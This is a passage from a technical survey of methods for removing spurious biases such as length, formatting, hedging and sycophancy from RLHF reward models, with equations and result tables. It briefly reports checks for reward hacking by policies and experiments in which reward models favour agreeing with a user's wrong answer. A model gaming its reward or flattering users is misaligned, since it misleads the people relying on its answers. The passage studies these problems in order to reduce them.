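A more direct solution is to ask annotators why they preferred something. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots. Its method, ReCouPLe, compares two *trajectories* (sequences of observations and actions) and uses a short reason for the preference, such as "the cube is larger".

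A trainable encoder turns each trajectory into a vector $\phi$, and a frozen language model turns the task description and the reason into vectors $\theta$ and $\psi$. The reward is $\phi^\top\theta$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part along the reason and a part perpendicular to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

The reward splits accordingly into $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel^\top\theta$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp^\top\theta$. For example, let $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (0.8, 0.6)$, and suppose the annotator prefers trajectory A.

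| Trajectory | $\phi$ | $r_\parallel$ | $r_\perp$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, preferred | (2, 1) | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| B | (1, 3) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The total reward wrongly favors B. A standard loss would correct this by changing any feature that distinguishes the trajectories. ReCouPLe instead applies the Bradley-Terry loss to $r_\parallel$ alone, so the stated reason has to explain the preference. A second loss, the squared difference in $r_\perp$, pulls the two $r_\perp$ values, 0.6 and 1.8, together. A looser variant only encourages the gap in $r_\parallel$ to exceed the gap in $r_\perp$, which suits data where trajectories differ in many legitimate ways. Another penalty keeps $r_\parallel$ from making up the entire reward.

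In the main experiment, a robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red in two training tasks and always blue in the other two, and the test swaps the colors. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly after the swap, when the models work from images.

| Reward model | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one task at a time | 0.167 | 0.610 | 0.460 | 0.053 |
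| Standard, all four tasks | 0.533 | 0.867 | 0.833 | 0.587 |
| Reasons as an additional loss, no projection | 0.807 | 0.967 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
| ReCouPLe, strict variant | 0.960 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 |

Training on all four tasks helps even without reasons. The tasks act like the environments in the identifiability theorems, because the link between color and preference changes across tasks while size stays relevant. Adding reasons helps a lot more when the models receive images, but much less when they receive the simulator's state. With state inputs, average accuracy after the swap was 0.864 for the standard model trained on four tasks and 0.878 for ReCouPLe. Without the loss on $r_\perp$, ReCouPLe's accuracy fell to 0.745.

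Hwang and colleagues also found that annotators needn't explain every choice. With state inputs and two training tasks, ReCouPLe ranked 82.0% of the swapped "pick" pairs correctly when all training pairs had reasons, and 78.3% when only a quarter did. A standard model trained only on the "pick" task ranked 54.0% correctly. Reasons can also help on new tasks. In another simulator, accuracy on a task absent from training was 66.3% with ReCouPLe and 54.7% with the standard multi-task model.

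A reason alone doesn't specify what "larger" looks like. If the larger cube were red in every training pair, the encoder could represent redness along the direction for "larger" and still satisfy all the losses. The color experiments avoid this by combining tasks with opposite colors, so both the reasons and the variation between tasks probably help separate size from color.

The reasons in these experiments came from the simulators and were generally correct, but human annotators may not know why they preferred an answer. Someone swayed by a confident tone could give accuracy as the reason, and ReCouPLe would then treat confidence as evidence of accuracy.

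## Does contrastive training produce cleaner representations?

Contrastive training pulls the representations of similar items together and pushes those of dissimilar items apart. It can filter out spurious attributes without labels for them, but whether it does depends on which items it treats as similar. Pushing preferred responses away from rejected ones strengthens whatever separates them, including any difference in length. To learn that length doesn't matter, a reward model has to compare responses of equal quality but different lengths.

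### How the contrastive loss differs from the preference loss

Take a representation $h$, a positive example $h^+$ that should be close to it and a negative example $h^-$ that should be far away. One common loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \sigma\big(\cos(h, h^+)\big) - \log\big(1 - \sigma(\cos(h, h^-))\big)$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and $-1$ for opposite ones.

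The Bradley-Terry loss compares two scores, so differences between representations don't affect it unless they change the reward head's output. The contrastive loss compares the representations themselves. Suppose the first coordinate of $h$ encodes quality, the second encodes length, and the reward head uses only quality. The preferred response is at $(1, 2)$, and the table shows two possible positions for the rejected response.

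| Rejected response | Score gap | Bradley-Terry loss | Cosine similarity | Contrastive loss (negative term) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 2)$ | 1 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 1.24 |
| $(0, -2)$ | 1 | 0.31 | $-0.89$ | 0.34 |

Moving the rejected response along the length coordinate leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but greatly reduces the contrastive loss. It could also make the head more biased, because if preferred responses are usually longer, a wider separation along length makes the head's weight on length grow faster.

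### Early experiments with contrastive reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, plotted a standard reward model's representations in two dimensions and found that preferred and rejected responses overlapped heavily. They took this as a sign that the model was missing subtle differences. But the overlap may be harmless because a reward model only has to rank answers to the same prompt, and a good answer to one prompt can lie close to a bad answer to another.

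They added a contrastive loss to the preference loss and tried two methods from other fields. SimCSE runs the same input through the network twice, with different units randomly switched off each time. The two results form a positive pair, and the other items in the batch serve as negatives. SwAV groups representations into clusters and trains the network to predict the cluster of one version of an input from another version of the same input. They applied each method either to the responses' representations or to the differences between them, $h_w - h_l$ and $h_l - h_w$.

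With SimCSE, the representations of preferred and rejected responses overlapped less. Rewards were also steadier during reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and the resulting policies did slightly better in GPT-4's comparisons. Applying SimCSE directly to the responses gave the best overall results.

None of this is evidence of filtering. The contrastive losses don't use the preference labels, and SimCSE pushes each response away from all the others in the batch, whether they are better, worse or just longer. The experiments didn't test for length bias either.

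Another of their experiments suggests that easy separation can be a bad sign. They trained a reward model on only the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, measured by the average score gap across ten reward models. The training loss quickly fell toward zero while the validation loss rose. They attribute this to the model learning surface patterns.

### GoalRM: contrasting preferred and rejected responses

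Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, use the preference labels to decide what to contrast. Their method, which Yang and colleagues later included as a baseline under the name GoalRM, does the following for each preference pair:

1. Pick two random positions in the preferred response. The hidden state at the earlier one is the source, and the hidden state at the later one is the positive goal.
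2. Pick another source at random from the preferred response and a negative goal from anywhere in the rejected one.
3. Raise the cosine similarity between the source and goal in step 1, and lower it for those in step 2.

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$, with $\lambda = 0.5$. (The published contrastive loss lacks the minus signs, presumably a misprint, since minimizing it would push the positive examples apart.)

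Nath and colleagues interpret the similarity as a *Q-value*, the expected future reward of taking an action in a given state. Here the state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is reaching a goal such as a correct solution. Suppose a model $f$ learns to distinguish goals that really follow from a state $s$ from goals drawn equally often from a fixed pool. The best possible $f$ satisfies

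$$e^{f(s,g)} = \frac{p(g \mid s)}{p_{\text{pool}}(g)}$$

where $s$ includes the latest token. For any one goal $g$ the denominator is constant, so $f$ increases with the probability of reaching that goal.

This holds only loosely for GoalRM. Its negative goals come from the rejected response to the same prompt, not from a fixed pool. Cosine similarity is also bounded between $-1$ and 1, so the ratio stays between 0.37 and 2.72.

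After training, the goal is usually the average final-token representation of all preferred training responses. A token's Q-value is the cosine similarity between its representation and this average.

### GoalRM's accuracy

For mathematics, Nath and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 257,584 pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution to problems from GSM8K and MATH. The table shows AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. In the last column, the goal states were sampled at random, so negatives could come from solutions to other problems.

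| Test set | Standard model | GoalRM | Random goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.626 |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.832 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| ASDiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| MAWPS | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.760 |
| SVAMP | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.802 |

GoalRM did better than the standard model on all seven sets. With random goals, most of the gain disappeared, and the model did worse than the standard one on five sets. This is probably because solutions to different problems differ in topic, so the model can satisfy the contrastive loss by encoding the topic. When both responses answer the same problem, topic no longer separates them, and the model has to encode some other difference.

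Correctness always separates preferred from rejected responses in mathematics, but in dialogue, tone or formatting may separate them just as well. Two positions in the same response usually share a tone and a layout, and the rejected response may have different ones, so GoalRM's loss favors encoding both. GoalRM raised pairwise accuracy from 68.2% to 70.5% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but this doesn't show which features produced the gain.

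Policies trained against GoalRM were also better at mathematics, by 1.7 points on average (weighted by test set size). Nath and colleagues then extended training to five episodes to look for reward hacking. Accuracy held up with both GoalRM and the standard model, so the experiment doesn't show that contrastive training protects against hacking.

### Filtering and steering generation with Q-values

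Q-values can be computed for unfinished text, so a bad solution can be abandoned early. Nath and colleagues took 50 solutions per problem, discarded any whose Q-value fell below zero at any token, and chose the answer by a vote among the rest. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.0% on GSM8K and from 55.6% to 59.6% on MATH. Stopping each solution at its first negative Q-value would have saved 25.5% of the tokens on GSM8K and 55.6% on MATH.

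The main benefit is not having to finish all 50 solutions. A vote among the five with the highest GoalRM scores was just as accurate (86.2% and 59.7%), but it requires finishing them all. The Q-value also adds little information to the score, since their correlation on partial solutions was about 0.98. Replacing the linear reward head with a small neural network lowered the correlation to about 0.9.

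A chat model was steered by favoring continuations close to the average representation of 20 highly rated responses. GPT-4 preferred the steered responses to those of a model fine-tuned on the same examples in 54.8% of cases for helpfulness, 56.1% for correctness, 58.3% for coherence and 60.8% for complexity.

The comparison didn't control for length. In one published example, the baseline correctly identifies a text as a prose poem, and the steered response gives the same answer and then defines prose poetry. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from a bias toward longer answers, in either the representation or GPT-4.

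### Why pairs of equal quality work differently

A *tie* is a pair of responses labeled as equally good. If they differ only in a spurious attribute, any gap $m$ between their scores is an error. Counting each response as the winner half the time gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest when $m = 0$. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, derive its gradient for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a linear reward head it takes the same form:

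$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}}{\partial w} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{m}{2}\big)\,(h_1 - h_2)$$

Features that the two responses share cancel out in $h_1 - h_2$, so the tie changes only the weights on the features that differ.

The reward model from the earlier example adds 0.5 points per hundred words. Answer A and its padded version differ by 300 words, so $m = 1.5$. The gradient is zero for the weight on quality and $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.635 \times 3 = 0.95$ for the weight on length. A training step of size 0.1 lowers the length weight from 0.5 to about 0.4. Once the length weight reaches zero, both answers receive the same reward and the tie has no further effect.

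Like the MMD penalty, ties constrain only the score, so the representation may still encode length. Removing length from the representation would require a stronger constraint, such as using the two versions of A as a positive pair in the contrastive loss. The matched-pair methods below instead change the training pairs and keep a loss on scores or preference probabilities.

### RRM: answers borrowed from other prompts

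Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, create ties without naming an attribute. They distinguish reasons for a preference that depend on the prompt from *artifacts*, such as length or bold text, that depend only on the responses. For each prompt, they borrow four responses from two other prompts and add 14 pairs:

- In eight pairs, one of the prompt's own responses, preferred or rejected, beats a borrowed one.
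- In the other six, two borrowed responses tie.

Neither of two answers about cooking helps with a question about taxes, so a model that favors the one with bold text must be relying on something other than relevance.

Liu and colleagues trained a standard model on their original 700,000 pairs. They ran this model on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which left 2.4 million pairs in total. The selection probably matters a lot, because a model biased toward length makes most of its mistakes on pairs where the shorter response should win. About 60% of preferred responses in the original data were the longer ones, while preferred responses in the augmented data were slightly shorter on average.

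Their reward model reads both responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better, instead of giving each a scalar score. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%, with the largest gain on difficult chat prompts (from 51.54% to 65.57%), but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. The ties may also do some harm, because an arithmetic error is wrong whatever the prompt, and labeling a correct and an incorrect borrowed solution as tied teaches the model to overlook it.

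They also trained policies with DPO on responses ranked by each reward model. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat GPT-4's, with and without a correction for length.

| Reward model | Win rate, corrected | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

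The ties contributed almost nothing to the improvement. Most of it came from the pairs in which an answer to the right prompt is preferred. These pairs reduce length bias by making length a worse predictor of the label.

Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on the augmented data removes the influence of artifacts on the preference label, but the augmentation doesn't guarantee this for the trained model. Every added pair contains at least one off-topic response, so a flexible model could learn to ignore length in those pairs and still use it when both responses are on topic. In a test with a planted phrase, RRM picked responses containing the phrase less often than the standard model did, so some of what it learns seems to carry over to on-topic pairs.

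### Rewriting a response to change only its length or content

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, AAAI 2026) builds pairs specifically to target length bias. It starts with 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response is longer, and uses GPT-4o-mini to write two kinds of variants. *Content-fixed* variants keep the meaning but match the length of the other response, for example by cutting filler. *Length-fixed* variants keep the length but change the content, for example by removing details or substituting wrong information.

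The content-fixed variants test whether a preference comes from length. If a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B, but prefers B once A has been cut to B's length, the original preference probably came from length. Kim and colleagues flagged 47.43% of pairs because more than half of their variants reversed the ranking. That figure may overstate length bias. The scorer was OpenLLaMA-3B, a base language model, and a scorer that judges quality poorly would also change its rankings often when responses are reworded.

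For each flagged pair, they trained the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also trained it to prefer each original response to its degraded length-fixed variant. This produced 412,286 training pairs.

The method assumes that GPT-4o-mini can shorten a response without making it less informative. If shortening removes something useful, B should rank above the shortened A, even though the original A may have been better than B. A classifier checked whether the variants kept or changed the meaning as intended and rejected about 1% or less of each kind.

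The table compares reward models built on OpenLLaMA-3B and the policies trained against them. Accuracy on short winners is measured on pairs from Chatbot Arena where people preferred a much shorter response. Chatbot Arena is a site where people compare chatbots. The policies' opponent was Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Reward model | Accuracy on short winners | RewardBench | Policy's win rate, corrected for length | Policy's win rate | Average length |
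|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.9% | 48.6% | 18.97% | 28.45% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 46.3% | 49.6% | 12.19% | 11.34% | 1,026 |
| Fine-tuned on rewritten pairs | 49.3% | 50.6% | 37.18% | 32.55% | 1,118 |

Accuracy on short winners doubled, but only to chance level, and all three models scored close to chance on RewardBench. The fine-tuned model has clearly lost its preference for long answers, but these figures don't show that it learned to judge content instead. The policy results are more encouraging because the win rate rose even without the length correction, while answers became much shorter.

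### Choosing which ties to train on

Rewriting takes a lot of resources, and not every tie is useful. Moya and colleagues show that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, and that some ties even increase reliance on spurious features. They recommend choosing the ties with the largest score gaps, which requires only running the model. Under simplified statistical assumptions about the ties, this is the best selection method that uses only the gaps.

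They tested the rule on two tasks with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained by DPO. In one, the model recommended hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age correlated with quality during training. In the other, safe responses usually contained more emojis. They reversed both correlations at test time. With 500 ties, accuracy on the hotel task was 92.1% when they chose the ties by score gap and 74.6% when they chose them at random. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

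True ties are easy to create in these tasks because deleting an emoji doesn't affect whether an answer is safe. No equally simple edit removes flattery or a confident tone and leaves everything else intact. *DynaCF* (2026) tries to neutralize the preferred response's formatting, verbosity or tone and measures how far the score gap moves. When it can't produce a valid rewrite, it sets the pair's sensitivity to zero, so it can miss a bias that is hard to edit out. Even imperfect matched pairs can help locate a spurious feature inside a reward model after training.

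## Can a spurious signal be removed from a finished reward model?

Many developers use a reward model that somebody else trained and may lack the data or compute to retrain it, but they can still edit its activations or its reward head. Matched pairs, such as a concise and a padded version of the same answer, show how the representation varies with an attribute, and an edit can then remove that variation. Such edits have reduced biases involving length, hedging and Markdown formatting with a small loss of accuracy. They have not worked for agreement with the user, because they remove helpful agreement as well as harmful agreement.

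### Null-space projection

Fein and colleagues locate a bias by comparing averages. They run responses with and without the attribute through the reward model and record the final layer's hidden state at each response's last token, which serves as the representation $h$. The *difference-of-means probe* is the direction from one group's average to the other's, scaled to length 1:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_+ - \bar h_-}{\|\bar h_+ - \bar h_-\|}$$

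For length, one group has padded correct solutions to school mathematics problems, and the other has concise correct solutions to the same problems. For hedging, one group begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other begins "The answer is". In each case, both groups give the same answers to the same questions, so most other features cancel out in the difference.

*Null-space projection* then removes the component of $h$ along this direction:

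$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

The strength $\alpha$ is 1 for complete removal. Let $h = (3, 1, 2)$, $p = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and the reward head $w = (1, 0.5, 1)$. The component of $h$ along $p$ is $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$. Subtracting $2.2\,p$ gives $h' = (3, -0.32, 0.24)$, and the score falls from 5.5 to 3.08. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the score would fall to 4.29. A response with no component along $p$ would keep its score, so the edit changes the difference between the two responses' scores.

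With a linear head, the new score is

$$w^\top h' = w^\top h - \alpha\,(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$$

The edit therefore works like a length penalty. The model's activations measure the length, and the head's weight along $p$ sets the size of the penalty. If the model penalizes length, $w^\top p$ is negative and the edit gives long responses a bonus. Leaving $h$ alone and changing the head to $w' = w - \alpha(w^\top p)\,p = (1, -0.16, 0.12)$ would produce the same scores.

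To remove several biases at once, Fein and colleagues first make the directions perpendicular with the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each direction its overlap with the earlier ones. Otherwise the edit would remove any shared component twice.

### Which biases projection reduced

**Length.** In the padding test described earlier, the models scored correct solutions above incorrect ones at the following rates before and after projection.

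| Reward model | Concise correct solutions | Padded correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, had favored padded solutions. Projection lowered its accuracy on them to about chance. This is an improvement in a sense, because the model was already at chance on concise solutions and had just been choosing the longer text. The other four models had penalized padding, and projection raised their accuracy on padded solutions, though the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B wasn't statistically significant.

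Before projection, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterward, the loss was at most 1.8 points, and two models did slightly better when the correct answer was hedged. But a reward model should still prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged one, and projection weakened this preference too. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the correct answer in 99.7% of the cases where it had ranked the answers correctly, and projection reduced this to 65.4%. Where it had ranked the answers incorrectly, the rate fell from 98.6% to 33.7%, so the remaining preference depends on whether the model had ranked the answers correctly.

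Reward models can also favor an answer because of where it appears in a list of options. Projection reduced this bias much more in some models than in others. On multiple-choice versions of the mathematics problems, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it was 7.6 points before projection and 7.7 after.

Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which version each model scored highest. Ideally, a model would prefer high confidence on the questions it can answer. At a removal strength of $\alpha = 1$, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it stayed at 0.35 in the Llama model, and at $\alpha = 1.5$ it was close to zero in both.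 The direction evidently carries useful information in some models, so developers need labeled examples to choose the strength.

Fein and colleagues also tested how much of each attribute a single direction captures. They trained a linear classifier to recognize the attribute from $h$, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier on what was left. For length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 for the first classifier to 0.509 for the second, where 0.5 is chance. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so this smaller model encodes length along several directions.

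### What projection costs

On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy was 70.1% before the edits and 69.3% after removing the length, position, hedging and confidence directions together. Fein and colleagues ran a statistical test that ruled out a loss of more than 5 points. This margin is lenient, since 5 points separate the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard, but the measured losses were much smaller.

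The edits can also shrink the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, which accuracy doesn't measure. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction reduced the average gap from 20.2 to 5.2. Developers would therefore have to readjust the KL coefficient before they could tell whether the edit itself had improved a policy.

The length direction was derived from mathematical text, and the effect of removing it is harder to judge on other text. On RewardBench 2, removing it reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised the correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues interpret this increase as the correction of an excessive penalty on length. But AllenAI-Llama-8B already tended to give longer responses higher scores on this benchmark, so the edit may have introduced a length bias. The correlation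 can't show which interpretation is right because, like those reported for ODIN, it pools responses to different prompts.

A more practical test is *best-of-N selection*, which takes the response with the highest reward model score from several responses to the same prompt. For this test, Fein and colleagues built new length probes from the longest and shortest of 64 responses to each of 293 everyday requests. On new requests, the average strength of the correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. An existing correction, which fits one relation between score and length across all prompts, left it at 0.12, although it almost eliminated the correlation when responses to all prompts were pooled.

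After a correction for length, the edited model's choices beat the original's more than half the time for four of the five models. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, at 46.2%. On mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less, as expected, since their scores hardly depended on length in that test.

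### Why user agreement resisted projection

In the sycophancy test, the user suggests an answer to a question. Each model was scored on the questions it answered correctly without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer to these questions, the model preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Fein and colleagues built a probe from responses that agreed or disagreed with the user and projected its direction out of the model's representations.

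The edit often reduced harmful agreement, but it reduced helpful agreement more. With AllenAI-Llama-8B on MMLU, acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 50.0% to 36.2%. On questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. On the mathematics questions, the edit raised acceptance of wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

Agreement with a user who is right and agreement with one who is wrong have similar representations. A linear classifier trained to separate the two cases had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.77. How much weight agreement should get also depends on the question. A user's suggestion is useful evidence when the model can't answer correctly on its own, but it should count for little when the model can. Projection removes the same direction for every question, so it can't treat these cases differently.

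Fein and colleagues expect projection to fail for another bias, a preference for text that resembles the output of particular language models, but the evidence for this is weaker. A linear classifier could partly recognize such styles, and its AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 after they removed one direction. A single direction therefore seems to capture much of what a linear classifier can detect, even if the bias is more complicated.

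### Sparse autoencoders

An averaged direction can mix several features. If the Markdown responses in a set of pairs also tend to explain code, for example, the difference between the averages will include both. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that CARP applies to responses, tries to separate features before anyone edits them. Its encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a much longer vector $z$ in which most entries are zero, and its decoder reconstructs $h$ from the few active ones:

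$$\hat h = b + \sum_j z_j v_j, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

Each feature $j$ has a fixed direction $v_j$, and $z_j$ gives its strength in a given hidden state. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps the number of active features low. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly to work out what it represents.

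Suppose feature 7 responds to bold text and has strength $z_7 = 2$ at some token. Setting $z_7$ to zero removes $2v_7$ from the reconstruction. At a token where the feature is inactive, zeroing it changes nothing.

Some researchers build new reward models on such features, but *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to edit existing ones. It requires no training because it relies on Llama Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The version it uses expands each hidden state from 4,096 dimensions to 131,072 features.

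### How SteerRM finds and removes formatting features

1. GPT-4.1 mini writes answers in Markdown and then removes only the markup. After filtering, 500 matched pairs remain, divided equally among code, mathematics, reasoning and chat.
2. The reward model processes both versions. For each feature, Sun and colleagues average the strength over all ordinary tokens and subtract the plain version's average from the Markdown version's.
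3. Each feature receives a *strength-stability score*, $\bar\mu_j / (\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon)$. Here $\bar\mu_j$ is the mean difference over the 500 pairs and $\bar\sigma_j$ measures how much the difference varies, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.
4. When the model scores a new response, SteerRM sets the ten highest-scoring features to zero and replaces the affected hidden states with the decoder's output.

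The score is higher for features that respond to Markdown consistently. If we ignore $\epsilon$, a feature with mean 0.6 and variation 0.2 scores 3, while one with mean 0.9 and variation 0.6 scores 1.5.

SteerRM searches for features only in layers 0 to 9, because Llama Scope's autoencoders reconstruct the reward model's activations well only there. The autoencoders were trained on the original language model, and reward training probably changed the later layers more. Most of the top 100 formatting features lie in layers 1 to 3, which makes sense because Markdown consists of specific characters that a network can recognize early.

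The selected features respond to formatting such as double asterisks, list markers and headings. But the automatic labels in a public database describe several of them by content, such as software installation or product attributes. Sun and colleagues identify these as formatting features based on the texts that activate them. One responds to headings and code blocks in software documentation, so removing it could also remove some information about a text's subject.

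### SteerRM on RM-Bench

RM-Bench, the style test mentioned earlier, covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. For each prompt it provides a good response and a subtly worse one, each written in three levels of style. On *Hard* pairs, the worse response has the more elaborate style, so a preference for formatting leads to errors. On *Normal* pairs, the styles match. On *Easy* pairs, the better response has the more elaborate style, so the same bias helps.

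The table gives average accuracy over six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |

Accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 7.3 points, with gains in all six models. Accuracy on Easy pairs fell by 5.1 points, as expected, because the removed bias had helped there. Normal pairs are the best measure of damage to the model's judgment of content, and accuracy on them fell in every model, by 0.2 to 2.2 points.

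SteerRM shrank the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy by about 30%, from 41.9 points to 29.5, so much of the style bias remains. Some of that change may come from reconstructing the activations rather than from zeroing the ten features. Reconstructing the activations of a single early layer, without zeroing any features, changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, and the main comparison doesn't include a reconstruction-only version.

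The number of pairs used to find the features matters more than Sun and colleagues suggest. In the Skywork model they tested, the gain on Hard pairs was 1.4 points with 100 pairs, 9.2 with 500 and 6.8 with 1,000, though they consider 100 pairs roughly as good as 500.

### Other models and other biases

The method also worked on a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B, a smaller language model with its own public autoencoders. Hard accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8%, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 83.3%, and Normal accuracy barely changed.

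To test another bias, Sun and colleagues took 200 mathematics and code pairs and added polite phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. This lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. They then used new matched pairs to find politeness features, and zeroing these features raised accuracy to 66.0%. The result is promising but reflects a difference of only ten pairs. Like the earlier sycophancy experiments, the test used only stock phrases.

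Reusing features across models was less reliable. Sun and colleagues identified formatting features in the Skywork model and zeroed those features in five other models, including the reward model from Tulu 3, an open project for training chat assistants.

| Tulu reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| With its own formatting features removed | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
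| With Skywork's formatting features removed | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% |

Tulu's accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 28.4 points, but it now exceeded its accuracy on Easy pairs, so the model had begun to favor simpler formatting. The loss of 10.4 points on Normal pairs shows that the edit also made it worse at scoring content. Transfer worked much better for URM, a fine-tuned version of the Skywork model. Its Hard accuracy rose from 53.7% to 67.9%, while its Normal accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. Models built on the same language model may share formatting features and still use them differently.

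### Why direct suppression failed when projection worked

Sun and colleagues also tried an edit without an autoencoder. At each target layer $\ell$, they calculated the average difference $d_\ell$ between the activations for Markdown and plain text, and subtracted it from the hidden states:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell - d_\ell$$

Average accuracy over the six models fell from 69.5% to 51.5%, close to guessing. They conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features. Yet Fein and colleagues also used an average difference, and their edits reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point.

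Direct suppression subtracts the same vector from every response, whether or not it contains Markdown. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for Markdown and 0 for plain text, so that $d = 1$. Subtraction changes the values to 0 and $-1$, which are still 1 apart. Projection instead sets both values to 0.

Just before a linear head, subtracting a constant couldn't change any ranking:

$$w^\top(h - d) = w^\top h - w^\top d$$

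Every score would shift by the same amount. SteerRM's comparison subtracts the constant at inner layers, where it can do harm because the later layers are nonlinear. For example, if a later layer responded to the square of the coordinate, Markdown and plain text would produce 1 and 0 before the edit but 0 and 1 after it, reversing the preference. The shifts probably also accumulate, because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector. A change at one layer therefore carries over to the next, where the edit subtracts a similar vector again.

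The results for individual models fit this explanation. After direct suppression, the Skywork model was 20.8% accurate on Easy pairs and 81.5% on Hard pairs, and URM was 20.3% and 80.9% accurate. Both models had acquired a strong preference for the simpler style rather than guessing, which the overall average conceals. They had also become much worse at judging content, with about 54% accuracy on Normal pairs.

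The experiment therefore shows that constant shifts at inner layers are harmful, but it doesn't show that sparse features are necessary. Zeroing a feature is more like projection than like a constant shift, because it removes more where the feature is stronger and nothing where it is absent. A fairer comparison would project the average Markdown direction out of the final representation.

### BiasReducer: editing the reward head

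*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) combines learned features with an edit at the final layer. It changes only the weights of the linear reward head and leaves the representation unchanged. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

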